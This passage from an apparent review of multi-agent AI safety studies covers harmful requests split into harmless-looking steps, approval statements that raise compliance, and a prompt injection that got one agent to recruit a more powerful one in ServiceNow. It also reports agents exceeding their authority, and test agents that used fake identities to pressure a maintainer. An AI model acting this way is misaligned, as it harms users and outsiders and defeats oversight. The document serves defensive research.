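The review also describes how agents' long-term memory can lose limits on authority. Suppose a manager at the invoice firm approves one invoice from a new supplier, but the system's memory records that the manager approved the supplier. The agents then appear to have permission to pay every invoice the supplier sends. One study found errors of this kind in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

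### Information lost between agents

A multi-agent pipeline can also lose information because agents rewrite it each time they hand over work. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 900 tasks in software and data engineering. In 232 of these tasks, they put a unique identifier, such as the name of a data source, into the system and measured how far it traveled toward the final agent.

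With GPT-4.1 mini, the identifier covered on average 96% to 100% of the distance when the agents could send it directly where it was needed, 78% when the work branched out like a tree, and 50% when several branches came together. Depending on the model, a hand-off in the converging arrangement lost the identifier 1.6 to 5.0 times as often as a hand-off in a straight chain. The agents that merged branches were the weak point, often leaving out information that only one branch had supplied. A safety limit known to only one department would be at the same risk of being left out.

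The arrangement of agents accounted for 7% to 40% of the variation in this score, depending on the model. Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for one arrangement, so comparing arrangements also means comparing different tasks, although they balanced the tasks by subject and complexity. The scoring also required an exact match, so an agent could pass on the right information in other words and still fail. Average scores also varied by model, from 63% for Llama 3.1 8B to 94% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B.

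Checking for an exact match can also lift a restriction that is still needed. In Wu and Gong's example, a message about a bug in the secret project Titan becomes "Improved login security" after two rewrites. A filter that searches for the project's name would find nothing, but the information still comes from Titan, and its restriction may still apply.

AgentCollabBench also measured a failure caused by agents seeing too much. The researchers gave a team of agents private identifiers in one task and found that 2.6% to 4.9% of the identifiers, depending on the model, appeared in the team's output for the next task. A harness could prevent these leaks by starting each task with an empty context, but this would erase any lasting rule the user had given earlier, unless the harness stored the rule elsewhere.

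### What each failure requires an agent to see

To prevent prompt injection, a designer should keep third-party text away from any agent that can take consequential actions. Software still has to check any values taken from that text, such as an account number. If the agent that acts must read outside text to do its job, restricting its context offers much less protection.

Preventing overreach, by contrast, calls for showing agents the user's limits. The payment agent needs the rule about approvals in its original wording when it prepares a payment. The firm's harness could insert the rule at every step, instead of relying on the planner or a summary to pass it on. The firm would gain nothing by hiding the rule, since the firm wrote it. Keeping unrelated private data out of the agent's context still helps, because the agent cannot misuse records it never receives.

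Restricting what each agent sees can make misuse harder to catch. To detect the shell company, a model has to see who made the request, the invoice and the firm's past payments. Some of that text comes from outsiders and may contain planted instructions. The firm could give the job to a model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no. Software would then use the answer to decide whether to hold the payment for a person to review. An attacker who took control of this model could delay legitimate payments or let a suspicious one through, but could not start a payment. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, and its value would depend on how well the model recognizes fraud.

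For secrets held by different departments, an agent needs to be told about the restriction but not necessarily the secret. The marketing agent could do its job without being told what Titan was, as long as it was instructed to keep the name inside the company or software checked its emails to enforce that rule.

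## Whether dividing work among roles adds a check or removes one

When the employee with the shell company asks for a payment, the request passes through the planner and the payment agent, and the reviewer then looks at the result. Each extra agent might add another chance to refuse. If the planner and the payment agent each let 20% of dishonest requests through, and their mistakes are independent, 20% × 20% = 4% get past both.

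Dividing the work could also remove a check. The planner might leave the judgment to the payment agent, which might treat the planner's step as a sign that someone has already judged the request. The system would then stop fewer dishonest requests than one agent working alone. Social psychologists call this pattern in people diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané found in 1968 that bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed that others had noticed it too. Experiments with language models have found both this pattern and its opposite.

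### Thirteen ways to arrange one model

Hagag and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o did more harm with an orchestrator and four specialists than alone, compared 13 arrangements of agents in all. They gave each one harmful requests from a malicious user: 100 to carry out in a web browser, 44 on a desktop computer and 160 for malicious code. Each run had one of four outcomes:

- planning refusal, when the system declines before it does anything;
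- execution refusal, when an agent declines after receiving delegated work;
- harmful action, when the system takes at least one harmful step but does not finish;
- harmful task, when it achieves what the user wanted.

Seven of the arrangements differ in how they divide roles. The simplest is a single agent with all the tools. In three others, an orchestrator plans for one executor, which receives a general goal, a detailed list of actions, or one action at a time. In the last three, the orchestrator directs two, three or four specialists that split the tools. The table gives the results for GPT-4o in the browser.

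| Arrangement | Planning refusal | Execution refusal | Harmful action | Harmful task | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 92.9% |
| One executor, general goal | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 83.3% |
| One executor, list of actions | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 92.9% |
| One executor, one action at a time | 82% | 4% | 11% | 3% | 92.9% |
| Two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 95.2% |
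| Three specialists | 43% | 5% | 25% | 27% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 97.6% |

Adding one executor lowered the rate of completed harm from 10% to 5%, though a difference of five tasks in 100 could be due to chance. The rise to 38% with two specialists is much too large to be due to chance. A developer who tested only for performance would still have preferred the specialist arrangements.

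Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to fragmentation. The orchestrator breaks a request into small, ordinary-looking steps, and each specialist starts with an empty context and receives only its own step. In one case, a single agent refused to write a fraudulent email, but an orchestrator had its specialists fill in the fields and send it.

Fragmentation can't fully explain the lost protection, because the orchestrator receives the user's full request, as the single agent does. With two specialists, the orchestrator refused only 40% of requests, compared with 75% for the single agent, so most of the loss occurred at an agent that had all the information. The orchestrator's instructions may be part of the reason, because they were to choose a specialist and write a specific instruction, and none of the prompts in the experiment mentioned safety. Asking the orchestrator to judge the request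 first might have restored some refusals, but Hagag and colleagues did not test this.

In the browser, the specialists were a poor second check, refusing only two of the 60 requests that the orchestrator had let through. The agents after the orchestrator did much better in the code tasks. With two specialists, the orchestrator let through 85.6% of requests, and the specialists refused about four in ten of those. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent asked to write part of a malicious program can often tell what the part does, while an agent asked to click a button cannot.

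Even so, the second check in the code tasks did not make up for the weaker first one. Refusals at either stage fell from 86.9% with a single agent to 50.0% with two specialists, and the rate of completed harm rose from 9.4% to 25.6%. Here, even a single executor raised the rate of completed harm to between 14.4% and 25.0%.

The desktop results provide little evidence about roles. Completed harm ranged from 2.3% to 9.1%, which is one to four tasks out of 44. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, so it may have been unable to do more harm.

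### Who talks to whom

The arrangements with an orchestrator are called star topologies because all messages pass through the center. Hagag and colleagues also tested two topologies without an orchestrator. In the chain, four specialists work in a fixed order, and each receives the previous one's output. In the mesh, any of four specialists can hand work to any other. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

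| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous of the three topologies in the browser and the least dangerous in the other two environments. A firm that chose its topology from the browser results would have picked the mesh, and a firm that used the code results would have picked the star. (The mesh also completed only 81.0% of harmless browser tasks, against 97.6% for the star.)

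Hagag and colleagues suggest that the mesh did well in the browser because each of its agents could see the user's goal and refuse. In the code chain, the agents design, write, review and test the program in turn. By the time the request reaches the second agent, it looks like a normal engineering specification, and only 8.1% of requests were refused at the planning stage. These explanations came after the results, and the experiment can't separate the factors they describe from other differences between the environments.

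The code chain's reviewer was told to check that the code was correct and complete, so it could approve working malware and still follow its instructions. This may explain why the chain's figure was 42.5% even with a reviewer. The invoice firm's reviewer has a similarly narrow job.

The last four arrangements varied memory. Agents in a star or a mesh could see only their own private state, that state plus their past reasoning, or the full history of every agent's actions and reasoning. Sharing the full history helped consistently in one of the six combinations of topology and environment, the code mesh, where completed harm fell from 20.6% to 15.0%. Completed harm rose in the code star (17.5% to 23.8%) and the desktop mesh (13.6% to 18.2%, or two more tasks), and there was no clear effect in the other three.

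The browser star is the most informative of these. When specialists were shown the full history, their refusal rate stayed at 2% and completed harm went from 31% to 33%. Refusals should have risen if specialists had complied mainly because they could not see what the others were doing. Giving an agent more context evidently doesn't make it take responsibility for judging the request.

### The newer models

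GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Hagag and colleagues tested five other models in the browser. The table compares each model's rate as a single agent with its highest rate across the six arrangements with an orchestrator.

| Model | Single agent | Highest rate with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% |
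| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% |

Picking the highest of six rates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the top three rows still differ clearly from the bottom three. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL looked fairly safe alone but did about four times as much harm with two specialists. The better aligned models hardly changed. On the code tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful requests under any division of roles and 1.2% of them in a chain.

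However, GPT-5.4 did worse in one setup than its rate of completed harm suggests. When an orchestrator gave one executor a list of browser actions, planning refusals fell from 93% to 61%, and the system took at least one harmful action in 28% of runs, compared with 3% for the single agent. Nearly all of those runs failed to achieve the user's goal, so the rate of completed harm rose only from 0% to 3%. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed 15.9% of harmful tasks with one executor and 11.4% alone, a difference of two tasks.

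All these results concern misuse. Hagag and colleagues did not test prompt injection, and none of their arrangements included a monitor, a filter or an agent assigned to check for harm. They used language models to score the runs. A spot check of 10% of the logs, after earlier corrections, still found that 7% of the scores were wrong. The researchers fixed the errors they found, but the unchecked logs probably contain a similar share of errors.

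### Separating the planner's effects

A comparison between one agent and a pipeline changes several things at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate them for a planner and an executor. They wrote 30 harmful requests, each in an openly harmful version and a version reworded to look like routine work, and put them to the executor in five conditions:

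1. The executor receives the open request directly.
2. It receives the reworded request directly.
3. A planner turns the reworded request into steps, and the executor receives them as an ordinary user message.
4. A planner turns the open request into steps, and the executor's system prompt states that the planner has validated and approved the task.
5. This is the same as condition 4, but starts from the reworded request.

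Let $C_1$ to $C_5$ be the shares of responses in which the executor complied under conditions 1 to 5. The effect of rewording is $C_2 - C_1$, the effect of the planner is $C_3 - C_2$, and the effect of the approval statement is $C_5 - C_3$. Their sum is $C_5 - C_1$, the difference in compliance between an open request made directly and a reworded one sent through the pipeline. Condition 4 is a separate comparison and is not part of the sum.

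| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Open request, direct ($C_1$) | 43.3% | 8.9% |
| Reworded request, direct ($C_2$) | 64.4% | 23.3% |
| Planner's steps, no approval statement ($C_3$) | 41.1% | 27.8% |
| Planner's steps, with approval statement ($C_5$) | 43.3% | 38.9% |
| Effect of rewording | +21.1 | +14.4 |
| Effect of planner | −23.3 | +4.5 |
| Effect of approval statement | +2.2 | +11.1 |
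| Total | 0.0 | +30.0 |

Two large effects canceled out for GPT-4o-mini, so comparing only the first and last conditions would miss them. For Gemini, all three effects increased compliance. It was the safest of the four executors when it received open requests directly, but it complied more than four times as often at the end of the pipeline.

The other two executors show different patterns again. DeepSeek-Chat's total was +21.1 points, with the approval statement adding 15.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 16.7 points less often when the prompt said that the planner had approved the task, for a total of −8.9. (It had GPT-4o-mini as its planner, while the others had Claude Haiku 4.5.)

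With only 30 scenarios, most of these figures are uncertain. None of the twelve separate effects, three for each executor, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although Gemini's total did. Liu and colleagues then added 84 scenarios adapted from published benchmarks. In the combined set, rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, and made no difference for Claude. Rewording is therefore the best-supported of the three effects. The pipeline totals were less stable. In the added scenarios, Gemini's total fell to +10 points and DeepSeek's fell to −6, which could be due to chance.

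It is somewhat unclear what the effect of rewording means, because no human checked whether every reworded request still expressed the same harmful aim. Some may have become requests that a sensible assistant would accept, in which case the executor did not miss anything in the text.

### A planner that refuses and a planner that rewrites

Liu and colleagues conclude that the planner protected GPT-4o-mini by refusing requests rather than by making them safer. They sent the 30 open requests through the pipeline with the approval statement. When the planner refused, the executor complied in 6.3% of cases. When the planner produced steps, the executor complied in 78.6%, compared with 64.4% for reworded requests sent without a planner.

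The comparison with 64.4% is weaker than it looks because the planner had already refused many of the requests that were easiest to recognize as harmful. GPT-4o-mini might have accepted most of the remaining ones anyway. The percentages are also consistent with very small counts, 1 case in 16 and 11 in 14. Still, nothing in these results suggests that breaking a harmful request into steps made it safer.

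Refusal also can't explain the whole drop of 23.3 points on reworded requests. The planner refused only 8.9% of those, compared with 46.7% of the open ones, so its refusals could account for at most 8.9 points, and only if GPT-4o-mini would have complied with every request the planner refused. The other 14.4 points must have another cause, such as warnings that the planner added to its steps, or chance. The conclusion is well supported for open requests but only partly supported for reworded ones.

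For a designer, the fall from 46.7% to 8.9% may matter more than the cause of the remaining points. The planner was a useful check when people said what they wanted, but it was weak when they disguised the request. GPT-4o-mini was weaker still as the planner, refusing 13.5% of open requests and 1.1% of reworded ones.

Liu and colleagues tested different wordings of the one-sentence approval statement. With the original sentence, the GPT and DeepSeek executors each complied with 60.0% of reworded requests that came through the planner. When the prompt instead told them to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell to 13.3% for GPT and 23.3% for DeepSeek. With a neutral sentence telling them to process the instructions, it was 70.0% for GPT and 46.7% for DeepSeek. Removing the claim of approval was therefore not enough to make GPT more cautious; it complied less only when told to evaluate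 the task.

The invoice firm could easily make this change in the payment agent's prompt. But the experiment's reported results do not show how the new sentence affected harmless tasks, and an executor that questions everything may also refuse legitimate work. The sentence is also only an instructed limit, unlike an approval check in the bank tool.

A further test used the same model as planner and executor. Gemini's total rose from +30 points to +65.6 and DeepSeek's from +21.1 to +41.1. GPT-4o-mini's became +17.2, and Claude's was −13.9. The simplest explanation for the increases is that Claude Haiku was a more cautious planner than Gemini or DeepSeek, so replacing it with either removed a check. The increases could also mean that mixing models is safer in itself, which would give the invoice firm a reason to stop running all its agents on one model. The test covered only four of the 16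 possible pairs, too few to show which explanation is right.

The general pattern in these results is more trustworthy than any one percentage, and several features limit how far the numbers apply to real systems. The main executors were small, inexpensive models. They had no tools, so a response could count as compliance if it gave detailed instructions for something harmful. The judges also disagreed. When three language models scored the same 898 responses, each pair agreed on 68% to 83% of them. The judge used for the main results scored GPT-4o-mini as complying 47.7% of the time in this set, while the other two gave 19.5% and 25.5%. With one of those two judges, the effect of rewording on GPT-4o-mini disappeared in a smaller sample.

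### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

The experiments described so far involved harmful requests. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary assignments in which safety conflicts with cost. In one, agents build a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

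The agents cannot do both. Twenty-eight of the patients have sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27 people. That costs $108,000, or $1,080 per patient, before counting anyone else. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases their program catches.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. On one task, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. A small gap on this task did not predict a small gap on another, which involved building a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12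 to 17 points.

To find the cause, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Each coder on a team was responsible for one module, and some noticed a problem but left it alone or explained it away. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviors reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they account for 84% of the gap.

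That is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, and the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. On the recommender, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. But earlier work points in the same direction. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found on 12 tasks that sub-agents concentrated on narrow problems and dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a related effect in models that only had reason to think others were involved, although it measured independent reasoning, not refusal.

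Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of adding reviewers, but none reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. A coder could not finish a module until either a separate reviewer, another coder, or the manager had approved it. In some versions, the prompt also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

Teams did best when one coder, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team close to or above the single agent, but on the recommender, the Opus 4.6 team was still 8 points short of it. The two measures seem to work differently. Having a safety lead increased both testing and repairs, while the written requirements barely changed either and probably made each coder more cautious.

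This remedy carries a risk that the experiment could not show, because it included no attackers. Letting one agent change every file goes against the principle of least privilege, and a prompt injection that reached that agent could do more damage than one that reached an ordinary coder. The invoice firm could reduce the risk by letting its safety lead stop any payment but not make one.

### When a reviewer is independent

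The opening calculation, in which two agents cut the share of dishonest requests from 20% to 4%, assumed that their mistakes were independent. Suppose each misses a share $p$ of such requests, and the correlation between their mistakes is $\varphi$, which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p).$$

With $p$ = 20%, this gives 4% if $\varphi = 0$ and 20% if $\varphi = 1$, when the second agent adds nothing.

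Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the mistakes of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models was 0.391. At that level, the two agents in the example would both miss 10.3% of dishonest requests, more than twice the rate if their mistakes were independent.

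A standard formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of independent reviewers. For $k$ reviewers with average correlation $\bar\varphi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}.$$

Nine models with $\bar\varphi = 0.391$ are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise this number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

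Choosing models from different developers barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. Kohli's task was unrelated to safety. People also disagreed about many of the sentences, but even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how shared errors affect models that grade other models. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random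 among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

A second model may still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. The study was also small, and Song discarded one set of reviews because its origin was unclear.

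A reviewer can also find errors without improving the result. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer. But it also rejected 35% of correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. It rejected 6.6 answers for each useful repair, while a reviewer from another model family rejected 2.3 and raised accuracy. Self-review did little damage mainly because the model that wrote the answers ignored 83% of the false rejections.

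Current models have similar trouble with code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review matched pairs of correct and incorrect programs. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect programs, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, 53% of the verdicts were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study tested for functional bugs rather than safety problems, and a model may recognize fraud more easily than a subtle bug. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a strong model is a strong reviewer.

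Outside information helped more. Telling the agent only that its work was wrong when it failed a hidden test, and giving it one chance to repair the work, raised the share of 20-step projects completed from 51% to 59%. The message was useful because it came from a test that the agent had not written and could not change.

The invoice firm's reviewer lacks this kind of independence because it can check a payment only against the reader's record. If a planted instruction has corrupted that record, running the reviewer on another company's model would not help it notice the error, but giving it the firm's list of supplier accounts would.

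## What permission limits prevent and what they cost

The invoice firm's reviewer sees a payment only after the bank has sent it, and compares it with a record that an attacker may have changed. With a permission limit, ordinary software checks each action before it happens and can use records that the agents cannot edit. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes software of this kind, describes the arrangement as "the model proposes, the runtime disposes", where the runtime is the software that runs the agents.

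### One payment, from request to bank

Suppose the payment agent wants to pay the €4,200 invoice, and the firm has rebuilt its pipeline around such checks.

1. The model outputs a request with fixed fields for the operation, payee, account, amount and order number. Software can test fixed fields without having to interpret free text.
2. A policy check compares the request with the task and with the principal, the person for whom the agent is working. It looks up whether this employee may request payments, whether a manager approved this order for this amount, and whether the account is on the supplier list. It returns "allow", "deny" or "ask".
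3. If the answer is "ask", a person decides. The firm might require this for new suppliers. The approval covers this exact payment and works only once.
4. A separate program, the only one that holds the bank password, confirms that nothing in the request has changed since the approval and sends the payment.
5. All this time the agent runs in a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses it can reach. If the agent wrote a small program to contact the bank directly, the connection would fail even though the policy check never saw the program.

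The policy check needs the same facts about authority that Li and Zhao say the model lacks, so it can test only what the firm has recorded.

### What each layer stopped

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a similar arrangement for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. The main test used 117 dangerous commands, each disguised to get past a check.

| Protection | Dangerous commands that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
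|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple rules applied to the command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full policy layer | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full policy layer and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The policy layer stopped 79 commands that would otherwise have run, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. The sandbox helps because a rule that checks a command's text has to cover every way of writing it, while the operating system checks which file the command tries to change. Jing also ran 88 commands with the real sandbox on and off. Turning it off let 45 more run, and no command ran only with the sandbox on.

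The test starts after the agent has proposed a dangerous command, so the 98.3% measures how well the layers contain the agent from that point. It is not a model's failure rate, because the test does not measure how often a given model would propose such a command.

For comparison, Jing told three models to require approval before anything dangerous and asked them to judge a sample of the cases. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. These figures make the models look worse than they would with a person present. The scoring treats a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent would approve its own request, and Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions. (Jing scored the policy layer in the same way.)

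The sandbox caused all of the 11.1% loss on harmless work (6 of 54 tasks). The policy allowed agents to write to some locations that the sandbox did not, so the operating system blocked tasks that the policy had approved. A developer could probably recover some of that loss by making the two lists of allowed locations match.

Enforcement software also has bugs. Jing's tests found four that reviews of the design had missed. In one early version, an attacker could get a file approved and then change its contents before it ran, and two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. At the invoice firm, this bug would let someone change the account number between the manager's approval and the payment. Another bug let an agent use one approval repeatedly. A third made the system refuse requests it should have considered, and these refusals looked like extra safety.

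The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands against the real one, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The rates nearly match, but the simulation had not predicted success for any of those five commands. One of them deleted a file on another drive, outside the area the agent had permission to work in. The experiment also covered only one computer and did not include agents that collude, which is a serious gap for a multi-agent pipeline, where one agent might approve another's request.

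### A reviewer under the attacker's control

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* comes closer to that case. Its pipeline has a validator that approves tasks and an executor that carries them out. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. The executor carried out every unsafe action when there was no authorization check after the validator, and none when there was, although the attacker still controlled the validator in every trial.

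The check combined a signed token, which proves that its issuer held a secret key, with a policy that looked up whether the action was allowed, regardless of the validator's decision. The researchers gave the attacker the key and tested each part alone. The policy stopped every unsafe action, while the token stopped none because the attacker could sign forged approvals. Even a genuine signature does not show that an action is allowed. Tokens should help against an attacker who lacks the key, but the experiment did not test this.

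The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the main policy copied the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so it could hardly make a mistake. The researchers then wrote a second policy without using the labels, and it worked equally well, but they had also written the tasks. The result is good evidence that a correct policy still works when the reviewer has failed completely, but it does not show that correct policies are easy to write.

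The validator, not the policy, blocked legitimate work. In another attack, a forged approval in a document led the validator to refuse 49% of legitimate tasks. Adding an agent that removed the forged approval before the validator read the document cut these refusals to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the policy blocked them, so the validator could be less strict without letting those tasks through.

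### How often agents overstep when nothing stops them

Permission limits are worth imposing only if agents would otherwise exceed their authority. Zhang and colleagues measured this overreach with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench and found it in 19.2% of runs. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks, each with an instruction $I$, a set of criteria $\mathcal{C}$ for finishing it, and a set $\mathcal{O}$ of actions that the user did not authorize. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any action in $\mathcal{O}$, even a harmless one. The researchers deliberately left those actions possible but made sure the agent could always finish the task without them.

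Across the 24 configurations of model, harness and reasoning effort, overreach rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where the unauthorized action did no direct harm, so a test for damage alone would have missed those cases.

Configurations that finished more of their tasks were no better at staying within their authority. The correlation between completion and overreach was practically zero ($p = 0.99$). However, three of the four models finished about 95% of their tasks, so capability by this measure varied little. The result is a reason not to trust an agent just because it finishes its work, but a wider range of models might show some relationship.

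Ordinary permission limits would have stopped some of this misuse. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace, and the agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. A sandbox limited to the workspace would have prevented that. Limits are harder to set when the agent misuses a power its job requires, as when the payment agent pays an unapproved invoice. The experiment did not measure how much of the 19.2% came from each kind of misuse.

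Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. The difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of task. This does not prove that asking prevents overreach, because something about a run could make an agent cautious, and so both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it always replied, had exact information about the limits, and was instructed to refuse anything beyond them.

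The 19.2% figure could be too low for these runs, because the scoring counted only the unauthorized actions listed in advance, and too high for everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures. Each run also had a five-minute limit, so a firm can learn little from the benchmark about agents that work for days.

### Borrowing another agent's permissions

Suppose the invoice firm lets its reader agent do nothing except read email. If the reader can send requests to the payment agent, and the payment agent treats them as legitimate, an attacker who controls the reader can make payments. What agent $i$ can bring about is therefore

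$$E_i = \bigcup_{j \in D(i)} P_j,$$

where $P_j$ is the set of actions permitted to agent $j$, and $D(i)$ contains agent $i$ and every agent it can get to act for it, directly or through others. A new link between two agents can enlarge $E_i$ without any change to anyone's permissions.

This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with agents in place of the compiler. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) found the problem throughout the current multi-agent systems it examined. In one test, an untrusted search agent got a smart-lock agent to open a front door.

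The Hacker News (2025) reported on the security firm AppOmni's tests of Now Assist, an AI product from the business software company ServiceNow. In one test, AppOmni created a user who could file support tickets but not read other people's, and this user filed a ticket containing planted instructions. When an administrator asked an agent to categorize the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a restricted ticket's contents into the user's ticket. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights and sent data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

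ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. By default, the product put agents deployed in the same place into one team and let them find each other. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and requiring a person to confirm before an agent uses a powerful tool. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its main remedies are settings that customers already have. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists the case as research into a risk, not as an incident with victims.

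A simple check of the user's permissions would not have helped. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that accesses a resource $s_{\text{target}}$ when

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R,$$

where $R$ is the list of who may access what. That covers an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. In the ServiceNow case, however, the agents were working for the administrator, who was allowed to read the restricted ticket. The person without permission was the author of the text.

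One remedy is to narrow authority with each delegation. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, argues that no agent should receive more authority than the one that delegated to it. The task, rather than everything the administrator can do, would have to set the initial authority. An agent asked to categorize one ticket could then pass on only permission to read that ticket. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes what happens without this rule in a system much like the invoice firm's. A user asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, but an email contains a payment request, and the planner passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool makes the payment because the credential is valid.

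*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require every agent's authority to trace back to a grant from a person. That helps only if the grant is narrow, because the authority in the ServiceNow case does trace back to a person, the administrator. Reid and colleagues add that when someone withdraws a permission during a long task, the system must interrupt the agents already using it. Narrowing authority also takes work, since someone has to translate "categorize this ticket" into a list of permissions, and agents can no longer call on help that nobody anticipated. The other remedy is to track which text came from whom, which requires labels on the data.

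### Tests that reached real systems

In several incidents in 2026, models being tested in hacking exercises took harmful actions on real computer systems. In these exercises, an agent had to retrieve hidden information from a practice target.

*Incident Report* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organizations. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

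The agents had far broader permissions than the task required, and none broke out of its sandbox. The institute had given them open internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, which created an unplanned channel between agents.

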